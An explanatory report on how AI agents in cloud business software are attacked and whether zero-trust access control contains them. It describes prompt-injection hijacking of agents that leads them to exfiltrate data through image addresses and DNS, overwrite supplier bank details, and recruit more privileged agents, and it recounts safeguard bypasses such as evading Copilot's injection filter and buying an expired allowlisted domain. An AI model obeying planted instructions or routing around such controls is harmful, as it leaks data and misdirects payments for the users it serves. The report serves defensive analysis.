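# AI agents in cloud business software: the security risks they add, and whether zero trust contains them

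## AI agents in cloud business software, and what zero trust requires

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions in other software. Cloud business software is software that companies rent over the internet for email, documents, customer records, accounting and support tickets. Vendors now sell the two together. An employee can ask an agent to look up a customer, summarise a month of correspondence and send a reply. The agent does this in the company's live accounts, using the employee's permissions or its own.

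AI agents let attackers do two new things. They can plant instructions in text the agent will read, and they can steal or misuse the agent's access. Before agents arrived, many companies were already moving towards zero trust, a security design that checks each access request on its own rather than trusting requests because of where they come from. It is unclear whether zero trust works as well for a program that chooses its next step by reading other people's text.

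It is hard to say how many companies run such agents. In November, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) quoted a widely repeated forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from under 5%. The forecast doesn't measure how many agents are in use, because a company can pay for software that includes an agent and never switch it on.

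### How an agent works

An account manager might ask an agent to find the customers whose contracts end in January and draft a renewal email to each. The program that runs the agent, called the host, first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the developer's standing instructions, the account manager's request, and a description of each available tool. The model then generates its output from this context. If the task needs outside data, the output is a tool call, which is one request by an agent to another system. In this example, the tool call is a search of the customer database.

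The model only produces text, so it cannot query the database itself. The host reads the tool call, attaches a credential and sends the request. The database checks the credential and returns the records. The host adds them to the context and runs the model again. The next output may be another search, a call that drafts an email, or a final answer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle and argues that security analysis should centre on the tool call, because that is where generated text affects another system.

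An incoming email, a new support ticket or a timer can start the cycle instead of a person, and the agent may then read and act with nobody watching.

Businesses automated office work long before AI agents, but a programmer fixed the steps in advance. For example, a program might copy the total from each incoming invoice into a ledger. A strange invoice might put a wrong number in the ledger, but unless the code has a bug, it cannot make the program open the payroll file, because no step does that. An agent has no fixed list of steps. According to Surapani and colleagues, earlier software agents worked within predefined sets of actions, while current ones turn a goal in ordinary language into a plan, choose tools based on the tools' descriptions, and revise the plan as results come back.

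Customers pay for that flexibility, but it makes permissions hard to set. The invoice rule's administrator can read the code and grant it permission only to read invoices and write to the ledger. This is called least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions are not fully predictable at deployment, but they do not offer an answer. Their paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

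### Whose permissions the agent uses

Every tool call to a protected system needs a credential. An agent can use the permissions of the person it works for, or it can have its own account.

Borrowing usually works through OAuth, a standard for granting one application limited access to another. The account manager logs in through an authorization server, then reviews and approves the permissions the agent requests, which might include reading contracts but not deleting them. The server then issues an OAuth token, a digital credential that the host sends with its tool calls. In the form now used for agents, according to WorkOS (2026), a vendor of login software, the token is short-lived and works with only one server, and the agent never holds the user's password. Stealing such a token therefore gives a thief less access than stealing the password would, but until it expires, an ordinary token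 generally works for anyone who presents it.

The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a piece of software rather than a person. Service accounts suit agents that run on a schedule or serve a whole department. These accounts, and the keys and tokens that go with them, are called non-human identities.

Neither choice is plainly safer. An agent that borrows the account manager's permissions can do only what the account manager could, but that may be a lot, since a senior employee's login often reaches years of mail and every shared folder. A separate account can have much narrower permissions, and the logs then show clearly that the agent acted, not the employee. But its permissions can also end up much wider, because an account that serves forty employees needs whatever any of them might ask for. An employee with few permissions may then be able to use the agent to do things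 the company would never have let that employee do directly.

People often confuse authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, with authorization, which determines whether that requester may take a particular action. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific action, because authority passes down a chain. Something can go wrong at each handover in this chain, which starts with a human user, passes through the company that configured the agent, the agent itself, and any sub-agents it starts, and ends at the system that carries out the request.

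A connector is software that joins an agent to a business application. Developers used to write a new one for each data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) offered a single open standard (MCP) to replace these separate connectors. If a company puts an MCP server in front of its customer database, any host that supports MCP can discover and call the server's tools.

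The standard spread fast. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and a growing share of them take actions. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) put downloads of the main developer kits at close to half a billion a month in July. Automated build systems download the same kit repeatedly, so the download figure is a poor guide to how many companies use MCP, but use is clearly growing.

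A common connector makes it easy to link an agent to many systems, which multiplies the parties that have to trust one another. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* lists a user, a host, one or more clients and servers, one or more authorization servers, and the business systems behind them. The rules for how these parties prove who they are are still changing. Dhamsania counts four rounds of tightening and warns that servers built to earlier versions may not have kept up. In June, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced an addition that lets a company's security staff grant access to connectors in one place, so that an employee logs in once and finds them already attached. Employees no longer see a consent screen for each application. Those screens were a nuisance, but they were the only point at which somebody looked at what the agent was about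 to receive.

None of this governs what happens to the text after it arrives. According to the Model Context Protocol's documentation, the standard covers the exchange of context, but not how each application manages that context or uses the model. A connector can follow every rule, including those for authentication and encryption, and still deliver a hostile email into the agent's context.

### Prompt injection

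Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types in the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system and plants the instructions in content that the agent reads while working, such as a web page, shared document or email. NIST (2025) makes much the same distinction in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, separating attackers who can query the model from those who can only alter the material it takes in.

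In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line of text in their CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't notice the line, but the model receives it with the rest of its input, and the candidate gets an interview.

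The indirect kind is the bigger worry for agents in business software, because their job includes reading text from outsiders. Anyone can email a company's support address, for example.

The weakness arises because models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as NIST explains. The developer's rules, the user's request and the candidate's CV all become one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts what comes next. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", and contrasts this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input as a command. Models have no equivalent protection, and he thinks it quite possible that they never will.

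Developers tag each passage to show whether it comes from the system's owner, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity reflects these tags. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to identify a passage's tag from that activity alone. Then they put a user tag on text written in the style of a model's own reasoning. The classifiers gave this text an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning and only 2% of being user text, so the style had overridden the tag.

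Training does give models some protection. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, most of the models ignored a plain planted command nearly every time. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the same command succeeded more than half the time. So the boundary seems unreliable rather than absent. Because it depends on how the attacker phrases things, a company has to assume that an agent will sometimes follow the wrong text. The practical issue is then what the agent can do when that happens.

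### What zero trust requires

Access control limits what a user or program can do, and for a long time companies handled it mostly at the edge of their own network. Firewalls kept outsiders out, and anyone logged in on the inside could reach many systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a NIST document also known as SP 800-207, describes how this stopped working. Remote staff, personal devices and cloud services left no single edge to defend, and an attacker who got through could move freely from one system to the next.

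The idea of doing without a trusted inside is older than the document. A group called the Jericho Forum was publicising it in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later gave it the name zero trust. What Rose and colleagues added was a definition that people could build to. Zero trust aims at "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on the assumption that an attacker is already on the network. They set out seven tenets, as ideals that a given company may not meet in full. In plain words:

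1. Everything that holds data or does computing is a resource to protect. That includes rented cloud software and, if it can reach company data, an employee's own phone.
2. Being on the company network earns no trust. A request from a desk at headquarters has to meet the same requirements as one from a hotel, and the company secures the traffic in both cases.
3. Access comes one session at a time, with the least privilege the task needs. Getting into one system does not open another.
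4. The decision depends on current facts: who or what is asking, from which device and software, at what time, for how sensitive a resource, and how far the behaviour departs from the usual pattern.
5. The company keeps watch on the security of every device and application, and can refuse one that is out of date or compromised.
6. Checks come before access and continue during it. A request for a new resource, or odd behaviour, can force a fresh login.
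7. The company gathers what it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses this to improve its rules.

Two components put the tenets into effect. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets the request through or blocks it. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which carries it out by issuing any session credential and signaling the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

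The location of an enforcement point matters because it cannot control what happens beyond it. At an airport, passengers go through a security checkpoint into a boarding area, where everyone is trusted because everyone passed the same check. Rose and colleagues call such an area an "implicit trust zone". The remedy is to make the zone as small as possible by moving the checks closer to each resource, as if every gate and shop had its own guard.

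The policy engine can evaluate each request in isolation or consider it alongside recent history. Evaluating requests in isolation is fast but will miss an attack that stays within the account's allowed role. With history, the system can also detect unusual activity within that role. In an example from Rose and colleagues, it sends an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100. This is anomaly detection, which flags behaviour that departs from a learned or specified pattern of normal activity. It was part of the zero-trust design from the start, although companies often buy it as a separate product.

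NIST followed the document with a voluntary practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. The agency worked with 24 collaborators on the guide's example systems, which other organisations can copy.

### One request, from start to finish

In the example of the account manager's agent, the company might place a gateway in front of its MCP servers to act as the enforcement point. Companies often have to do something similar with cloud software because, as Rose and colleagues note, many rented applications do not let customers install their own security components, which leaves customers to control access mainly through the requester's identity.

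The model outputs a tool call to search for contracts ending in January. The host attaches the account manager's token and sends the request to the gateway. According to the Model Context Protocol Blog, in the July 2026 version of MCP, no request depends on an earlier session, and the tool's name appears in a header. The gateway can therefore distinguish a search from a deletion without reading the message body. This suits zero trust well, because checking each request requires that it can be understood on its own.

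The gateway passes the request to the policy engine, which checks that the token is valid and was issued by the right server, and that this account manager may read these contracts. It also checks that the agent's software is on the approved list, that the machine it runs on is up to date, and that a request for forty records looks normal for this account. Every check passes, so the engine approves the request and logs the decision. The policy administrator then instructs the gateway to open the connection, the database returns the records, and the host adds them to the model's context.

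Next, the model produces a call to send an email. The mail system is a different resource, so the first approval does not carry over and the engine repeats its checks. The account manager is allowed to send email, including through this agent, so the gateway lets the request through.

Suppose that one of the forty records contained a planted instruction that changed the address on that email. The engine would make the same decisions as before unless the company had a rule about recipients or the message looked unusual enough to set off an alarm. The account is genuine, the token is valid and the agent is allowed to take the action. The inputs that Rose and colleagues list for the decision cover the requester, the device, the resource, known threats and, in some versions, past behaviour, but not the text that led to the request. Security specialists have long used the term "confused deputy"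 for a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, and an agent fits that description well.

The 2020 document partly anticipated this. Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no right to perform, or might steal the agent's credentials and impersonate it. They had in mind agents that help run the security system itself, and they gave the matter one short section near the end of the chapter on threats. They also acknowledged that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account can reach. A well-built system should stop the attacker from moving from that account into systems it has no permission to use. Zero trust is thus meant to limit the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach or change after taking over one account or agent. An agent's blast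 radius depends on how much access it had to begin with.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how far zero trust and anomaly detection contain a misused agent comes in several kinds, some stronger than others. Arguments from how models and permissions work, such as David C's, can establish that a gap exists but not how often attackers get through it. In a demonstration, a researcher makes an attack work against a real product, which proves the attack possible in that set-up, usually until the vendor fixes it. Incidents are breaches of real organisations. They show what attackers actually do, though the public record depends on what victims and investigators choose to publish. In a controlled test, researchers run many attacks under the same conditions and report an attack success rate, the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Only this kind of test allows a comparison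 of an agent with and without a defence, and its result holds only for the attacks the testers thought to try. In surveys, companies report what they have installed and what has gone wrong, and many surveys come from firms that sell security products.

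## Why a hijacked agent can pass every identity check

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice that arrives by email, compares it with the purchase order, keeps the supplier's record up to date and schedules the payment. Its own service account has permission to do all of this. An attacker sends an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. The file contains hidden instructions to replace the bank account on that supplier's record. The agent makes the change, and the company's next payment to the supplier goes to the attacker.

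The example adapts a scenario from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In the original, the attacker compromises a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses, then modifies contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own trusted identity. The invoice version is easier for the attacker, who needs only the address where suppliers send their bills.

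Nobody in this example steals a password or a token. An access decision normally depends on the subject (who or what is asking), the resource, the action, and the context, such as the time, the machine and the account's past behaviour. Suppose the supplier really has changed banks, the purchasing manager has confirmed it by phone, and the manager tells the agent to update the record. The subject, resource, action and context can all be the same as in the attack. Only the account number differs, and the number itself doesn't show that it belongs to a thief. A rule that depends only on those four inputs has to treat both requests alike.

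As logic, that is hard to dispute. What people can dispute is whether the inputs have to be so thin.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Attestation is All You Need* that the defender's toolkit on research supercomputers "checks identity, but not intent". They distinguish a rogue agent, which authentication keeps out, from what they call the hijacked authorized agent, which follows an attacker's instructions while holding a real user's login and file permissions. The hijacked agent passes authentication and authorization without breaking either. Li and colleagues argue that zero-trust deployments focus on who is asking and under what circumstances, and do not establish whether the resulting actions fit the task.

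### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on which language features people used, and Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files in its own directory so it could store them there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the billing records.

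The customer never had permission to access the billing file. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected them. The compiler could block writes to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could block only the billing file's directory, but someone with legitimate access might need to use it. It could block the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and programmers would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular write.

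Tymshare's first fix let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file, so a request to open the billing file on the customer's authority would fail. But some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but can't give it one for the billing file because the customer doesn't have one.

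The procurement agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It uses the company's authority to edit supplier records, but the account number comes from an outsider without that authority. Surapani and colleagues point out that agents differ from Hardy's case in three ways: authority passes through more intermediaries, the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command, and a probabilistic model whose output depends on its prompt selects the action.

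The last of these weakens the old remedies most. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the customer's output, so they could attach the right authority to each. An agent has no such separate lines, so something would have to determine, for every tool call, on whose behalf it is acting. If the model does that, the planted text can affect its answer. Capabilities work better, because an agent without a capability for bank details cannot change them, whatever it reads. Surapani and colleagues think that a system built on capabilities throughout would rule out the confused deputy, though they found no agent framework that enforces this along the whole chain of authority. Even in such a system, an agent whose job includes updating bank details would still have to hold that capability.

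David C is more pessimistic, arguing that developers can fix a classical confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit the harm instead of looking for a cure. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Once the procurement agent opened an invoice, it could do only what a supplier could do. A supplier can submit a bill or ask the company to change the supplier's own bank details, but cannot edit the company's records, so the attack would fail. The agent also couldn't schedule the payment, so the company would need a separate payment process that doesn't take instructions from the invoice.

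### The invoice against the seven tenets

Suppose the company has followed the seven tenets of zero trust, with an enforcement point in front of the supplier database.

| Tenet | What happens to the request | Could it stop the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect every system as a resource | The supplier database has an enforcement point, so the request gets a check | Only by making the other checks possible |
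| Give no trust to network location | The agent logs in over an encrypted connection, like everyone else | No |
| Grant least privilege, session by session | The account has permission to edit supplier records | Yes, if the job doesn't need that permission |
| Decide on current facts | The account, software, machine and hour are the usual ones | Yes, if a rule covers bank details or the edit looks unusual |
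| Monitor the security of devices and software | The agent's software is approved, up to date and unaltered | No |
| Keep checking during access | Editing a record can trigger a fresh check | Yes, if a person has to answer it |
| Collect data and improve the rules | The log records a valid edit by a valid account | Not in time, though it may help to stop the next one |

The check on software does not detect prompt injection because the attack changes only the text that the model receives. When an agent reads an invoice containing malicious instructions, its software remains exactly as the company installed it, so a scanner finds none of the altered programs or strange processes that malware leaves.

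Deciding each request on current facts has more potential. Rose and colleagues describe two ways to do it. A criteria-based system requires the request to meet every condition set for the resource. A score-based system adds up weighted evidence and compares the total with a threshold, so a middling score might be enough to read a file but not to change it. The hijacked agent would do well under either, because the usual facts about it are all in order. However, Rose and colleagues also let a company set stricter requirements for more sensitive data, and they want the people responsible for the business process to help write them. An accounts department, for example, knows that a bank account number needs more protection than a phone number. The standard therefore allows a rule that would stop this attack, provided someone thinks to write it.

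Comparing requests with an account's past behaviour is less likely to help here. A sudden burst of requests stands out, as in the standard's example of the personnel officer, but a single edit doesn't if the account makes similar edits every week. Researchers have separately tested how well monitoring detects subtler signs.

Under the tenet on continued checking, Rose and colleagues list the modification of a resource among the events that can force a new login. A new login, perhaps confirmed on a phone, shows the company that the right human employee is still at the keyboard. But an agent's host software just presents the same credential and passes, which confirms only the agent's identity, and that was never in doubt. A second check would help if it went to a person who could see the new account number and call the supplier on a known phone number. ASD's ACSC recommends human approval before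 high-impact actions, and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should determine which actions need it.

A clerk can fall for a forged letter about new bank details just as an AI agent can. A zero-trust system lets the clerk's edit through because the login is valid and the edit is within the clerk's job. Companies deal with this by requiring a phone call or a second signature. An agent, however, can repeat the mistake across many invoices before anyone checks.

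### What the 2020 standard conceded

Rose and colleagues acknowledge in their section on stolen credentials and insider threats (5.3) that valid credentials still give access to whatever the account can reach, whether a thief or a malicious employee uses them.

They also expected attackers to target accounts that already have access to something valuable, since one account no longer opens the whole network. A thief after money may value an account with access to payment systems as highly as an administrator's. The procurement agent's account has that access. Rose and colleagues suggest multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, to reduce the losses from a compromised account. That helps when somebody has stolen a password, but not when an invoice leads the agent, the account's rightful holder, to misuse it.

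Rose and colleagues come closer still to describing a hijacked agent when they warn that attackers could trick the software agents that help run the security system (5.7). This is Hardy's confused deputy, though they don't use the term. They worry that software may need only a key where a human administrator would need multifactor authentication, and they call how these agents should authenticate an open issue. They recommend regular retuning for agents that make mistakes on their own, but give no remedy for agents that an attacker has tricked.

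These passages show that the standard treats the misuse of valid access as a risk that would remain and should be confined to what one account can reach, though they don't establish that the gap is large. For the procurement agent, those limits keep an attacker out of payroll and the customer database, but the attacker can still schedule any payment the agent can.

### Permissions the task doesn't need, and permissions it does

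How much an attacker gains depends first on whether the agent has permissions it doesn't need. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, a company sets up an agent to install security patches and gives it broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. But installing patches doesn't require deleting firewall logs. If the company removes that permission, the agent can't delete the logs, however the request is worded.

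The same remedy may work for the procurement agent. If its job is only to compare invoices with purchase orders, it needs to read supplier records but not edit them. Without permission to edit, the agent may still follow the planted instruction, but the database will reject the resulting tool call.

Companies can limit an agent's permissions quite finely. According to Surapani and colleagues, least privilege for agents applies at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which values a call may contain, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent inherits. The procurement agent could have permission to correct a supplier's phone number but not its bank account. Ordinary OAuth permissions are often much coarser. A permission to send email, for instance, usually doesn't restrict the recipients or the purpose.

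Suppliers do change banks, though, so an agent responsible for updating their records needs permission to edit bank details. The attacker misuses that permission, and least privilege can't remove it without removing part of the agent's job. Li and colleagues make a similar point about sandboxes, which confine a program to a restricted area of a computer. Sandboxes offer limited protection against a hijacked agent because the agent still needs access to files, tools and the network to do its work.

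Permissions that an agent needs can also be harmful in combination. An agent may need to read confidential contracts for one part of its job and send email for another. Each action is allowed, but a hijacked agent can combine them to email a contract to a competitor. A system that checks each call separately would allow both.

The line between the two kinds of permission depends on how narrowly the company defines the task. The agent may need to edit the records of hundreds of suppliers over a year, but to process one invoice it needs access to at most one supplier's record for a few minutes. Several research groups have built systems that issue permissions for a single task and have measured how much of the problem this removes. But the attacker's invoice names the supplier whose record the attacker wants to change, so the narrowed permission could still cover that record.

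### Who gave the authority, and where the text came from

Two graphs from Surapani and colleagues help describe the remaining problem. The delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it to whom. The provenance graph shows where content came from and where it can go.

For the procurement agent, the delegation graph runs from the finance director to the agent to the supplier database, and each link is valid. The provenance graph runs from the attacker to an email, to the invoice, to the model's context, and then, as a new account number, to the same database. The mailbox appears in both graphs because the agent has permission to read it and because it contains text that the company has no reason to trust. Conventional access control examines the delegation graph. Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a tool call should use both graphs, so that the engine checks what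 authority is available and whether the content behind the request should be allowed to trigger its use.

They illustrate this with a calendar assistant. A user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The policy engine denies both the salary lookup and the email without having to recognise the text as malicious. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, and it is an easy case because the user had delegated permission only to read the calendar. The delegation graph alone would have been enough to deny both calls. Their invoice example is similar. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and the agent hands the work to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit. The sub-agent then carries out a planted instruction that the limit would have blocked.

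In the procurement example, the finance director has delegated permission to edit bank details, so only the provenance graph distinguishes the attack from honest work. The graph is awkward to use because the agent has to take the amount, due date and reference number from the invoice. If the engine blocked every value that came from an outsider, the agent could not pay anyone. A workable rule might let an invoice set the amount, up to the value of the purchase order, but never the bank account. That rule would stop the attack. It would also stop a genuine supplier from changing banks by writing to the company, but the protection is probably worth that inconvenience. Researchers have built agents that track the source of data in this way, and have tested how much less work the agents complete as a result.

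A further difficulty is that the information and the power to block tend to be in different places. Surapani and colleagues compare several positions for the enforcement point:

- A gateway in front of the supplier database would see a valid token and a new account number, but not the invoice.
- A wrapper around the editing tool would see the same values and could apply a rule to them, again without knowing what led to the call.
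- A guard inside the software that runs the agent could follow the whole sequence from the invoice onwards, but a call that took another route to the database would miss it.
- A check in the database itself would catch every call, but it often has little more than the credential to go on.

They therefore recommend several layers. They also assessed MCP servers with OAuth, a set-up that many companies could install today. They found that it checks the token and its permissions on every request, but has no policy on the values in a call or the steps that led to it, and that the token doesn't identify the human behind the request. They based these ratings on published specifications, so the ratings cover only what the design provides, and a particular company may have added more.

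### Whether the fault lies in the design or the implementation

Supporters of zero trust can reasonably reply that it was designed for situations like a hijacked agent, because it assumes that an attacker is already inside. It was meant to keep one bad account from bringing down the rest, not to guarantee that every account would behave. In the invoice attack, the hijacked agent doesn't bring down the other accounts.

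The scenario from ASD's ACSC is also weak evidence against zero trust, because the company in it broke most of its rules. The company granted broad access to reduce friction, reviewed permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and let other agents trust that agent's output without checks. ASD's ACSC recommends more zero trust, including a central policy decision point that verifies identity and authorization at runtime for every request.

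The definition of zero trust also leaves room for better rules. Rose and colleagues describe it as a set of guiding principles rather than a single architecture, and their tenets already let a policy take account of behaviour. They do not forbid a policy engine from using the source of an instruction as another attribute. On this view, the requests at the start of this section are identical only because the company gave its policy engine too little information.

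*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) provides the best experimental support, with a test very close to the bank-details attack. Mellafe Zuvic first audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a kit from the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before the call runs. He then gave LangChain a fixed tool call that replaced a merchant's payout account with an attacker's, and the default software made the change in a simulated payment system.

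Mellafe Zuvic sent the same call through ScopeGate, a policy decision and enforcement point he designed. ScopeGate denied it because the attacker's account was not on the operator's list of verified accounts. In a replica of a payment assistant, two inexpensive models each attempted an unauthorized payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. He also let another model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds, telling it the reason for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorized attempts succeeded. All ten legitimate calls went through.

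ScopeGate never checks where an instruction came from. It uses the usual inputs to an access decision, but describes the action precisely enough to include the account number. Its test results are good evidence in the defender's favor, at least where a company can list the correct values in advance. However, the test was small, used simulated payments, and was run by the gate's own designer. An earlier version of the gate also let a malformed amount through until his tests exposed the bug.

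ScopeGate's protection depends mostly on its list of verified accounts. Mellafe Zuvic requires that the list come from a source that no model output has touched and that it stay fixed for the whole conversation. An agent behind ScopeGate can pay a supplier's known account but can't approve a new one. When a supplier really does change banks, a person or a separate system has to update the list. The gate therefore stops the attack by taking the risky part of the job away from the agent, so the agent no longer needs permission to do it. That seems sensible for bank accounts, but it is harder to do for an agent that answers customers or sends documents to outside lawyers, because the right recipient and content change from case to case.

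*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a zero-trust design for agents in healthcare and calls its instructions to the model the most brittle of four defences. The other three limit the damage if the model obeys a planted instruction. A credential proxy keeps raw passwords and keys out of the model's reach, network rules block transfers to unapproved destinations, and a sandbox confines any code it runs. None of these would have protected the supplier's payment, because the agent used an approved tool to edit an approved database and did not need to see a key, contact an unapproved server or run any code.

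Some of the disagreement is about what "zero trust" means. Li and colleagues present their behavioural checks as an extension of zero trust, while a defender of zero trust could say that its tenets always included behaviour. A company buying a product gains little from settling this, because it needs to know what the product checks.

The remaining disagreement is about facts. To show that the design itself is at fault, a critic would need examples of harmful actions that get past a well-built system, with narrow permissions, rules on the values in each call and human approval for the riskiest steps. Damage done by a hijacked agent with broad, permanent access is weak evidence of a design flaw. The critic would also have to show that considering the source of the instruction when deciding whether to allow an action would block the harmful actions without blocking legitimate ones.

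The defender has to show that companies can write adequate rules before an attack, because almost any attack looks preventable once somebody has described it. Refusing legitimate work must also count as a failure. And if the system is safe only because a person approves every important action, that person deserves most of the credit. A fair test would give the procurement agent a few months of real invoices, including some with planted instructions and some from suppliers that really had changed banks. It would count both the stolen payments and the legitimate bank changes that the system refused.

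## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on deployed products

Since 2025, researchers have made attacks similar to the invented invoice example work on products that companies rent, including ones from Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow. Most of these attacks also begin with text from an outsider. A series of findings about Amazon's platform for running agents is different. One chat message could let an attacker in, but most of the damage came from permissions that Amazon's software granted by default.

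### Leaks from Copilot and Agentforce

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the employee's own mail, files and chats. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, published an attack on it called EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asks Copilot about a subject the email mentions, Copilot's search retrieves the email, and the instructions enter the model's context alongside any confidential material the search found. The model follows the instructions and puts some of that material into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker.

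Copilot read files on the employee's behalf that the employee was allowed to read, so it broke no access rule. Least privilege would have helped only if the employee had access to less. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but the researchers got their email past it. Microsoft also allowed images to load only from approved domains, but this failed because some approved Microsoft services would pass a request on to an outside address. Microsoft listed the flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711 and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10. It fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected.

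A gateway that checks calls to the company's tools would have missed this leak, because the data left through an answer on the employee's screen. Companies also have to control what an agent's answers can cause other software to do.

ForcedLeak, which Noma Security published in September 2025, worked in much the same way against Agentforce, the agents that Salesforce sells with its customer database. The attack began with a Web-to-Lead form, which companies put on their websites so that possible buyers can leave their details. Whatever a visitor types goes straight into the customer database. Noma's researchers typed instructions for the agent into the form's description box. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the new enquiry, the agent used its access to the database to collect customer data and sent it out in the address of an image.

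Salesforce also had a list of approved domains, but one had expired, and Noma bought it for five dollars. The check confirmed that the domain was on the list, but nobody had confirmed that it still belonged to the same owner. Zero trust calls for that kind of repeated checking, so this was a failure to maintain a sound control. Salesforce secured the domain again and, from 8 September 2025, blocked Agentforce from sending output to addresses outside an enforced list.

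A year later, Zenity Labs, the research group of the agent-security firm Zenity, got data out of Agentforce again, using a set of weaknesses it called SalesBleed. The attack started from the same kind of web form and needed no click from the user, according to 三村 (2026) in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that this time the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up the numerical address behind a name. An attacker who runs the server that answers the lookup can read any data hidden in the name, even if the computer never opens the page. The researchers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in the workplace chat service Slack, where employees would have some reason to trust a message from their own company's agent. 三村 writes that Salesforce has fixed these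 weaknesses too.

The 2025 repair restricted one route by which data could leave Agentforce, but strangers could still write into a database that the agent reads. That was probably a sensible choice, since companies want enquiries from strangers and no one can make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. But this kind of defence works only if it covers every route by which data can leave.

In August 2025 Zenity Labs presented attacks that took over agents from OpenAI and Google as well as Microsoft, without any action by the user, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* (2025).

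### One agent recruits another

ServiceNow sells software for managing IT problems and other internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni showed how an attacker with a low-level account could exploit this by writing instructions into a support ticket. When an employee with more access asks a simple agent to process the ticket, the agent reads the planted instructions, finds a more powerful agent on the same platform and gets it to carry them out. AppOmni found that the attack could copy sensitive data, change records and give an account more privileges.

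The simple agent could do hardly any harm alone, but it could send requests to other agents. An administrator who reviewed its tools would have found little to worry about. By default, ServiceNow grouped agents into the same team and let them discover each other, so no rule separated an agent that reads strangers' text from one that edits records.

The agents also ran with the permissions of the employee who started the task, not those of the person who wrote the text. The rule David C cites would have stopped the attack, because the low-level user could not have granted anyone administrator rights.

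The attack worked with ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow said its agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. AppOmni recommended splitting agents into teams by duty and putting the powerful ones in a supervised mode, where a person approves their actions.

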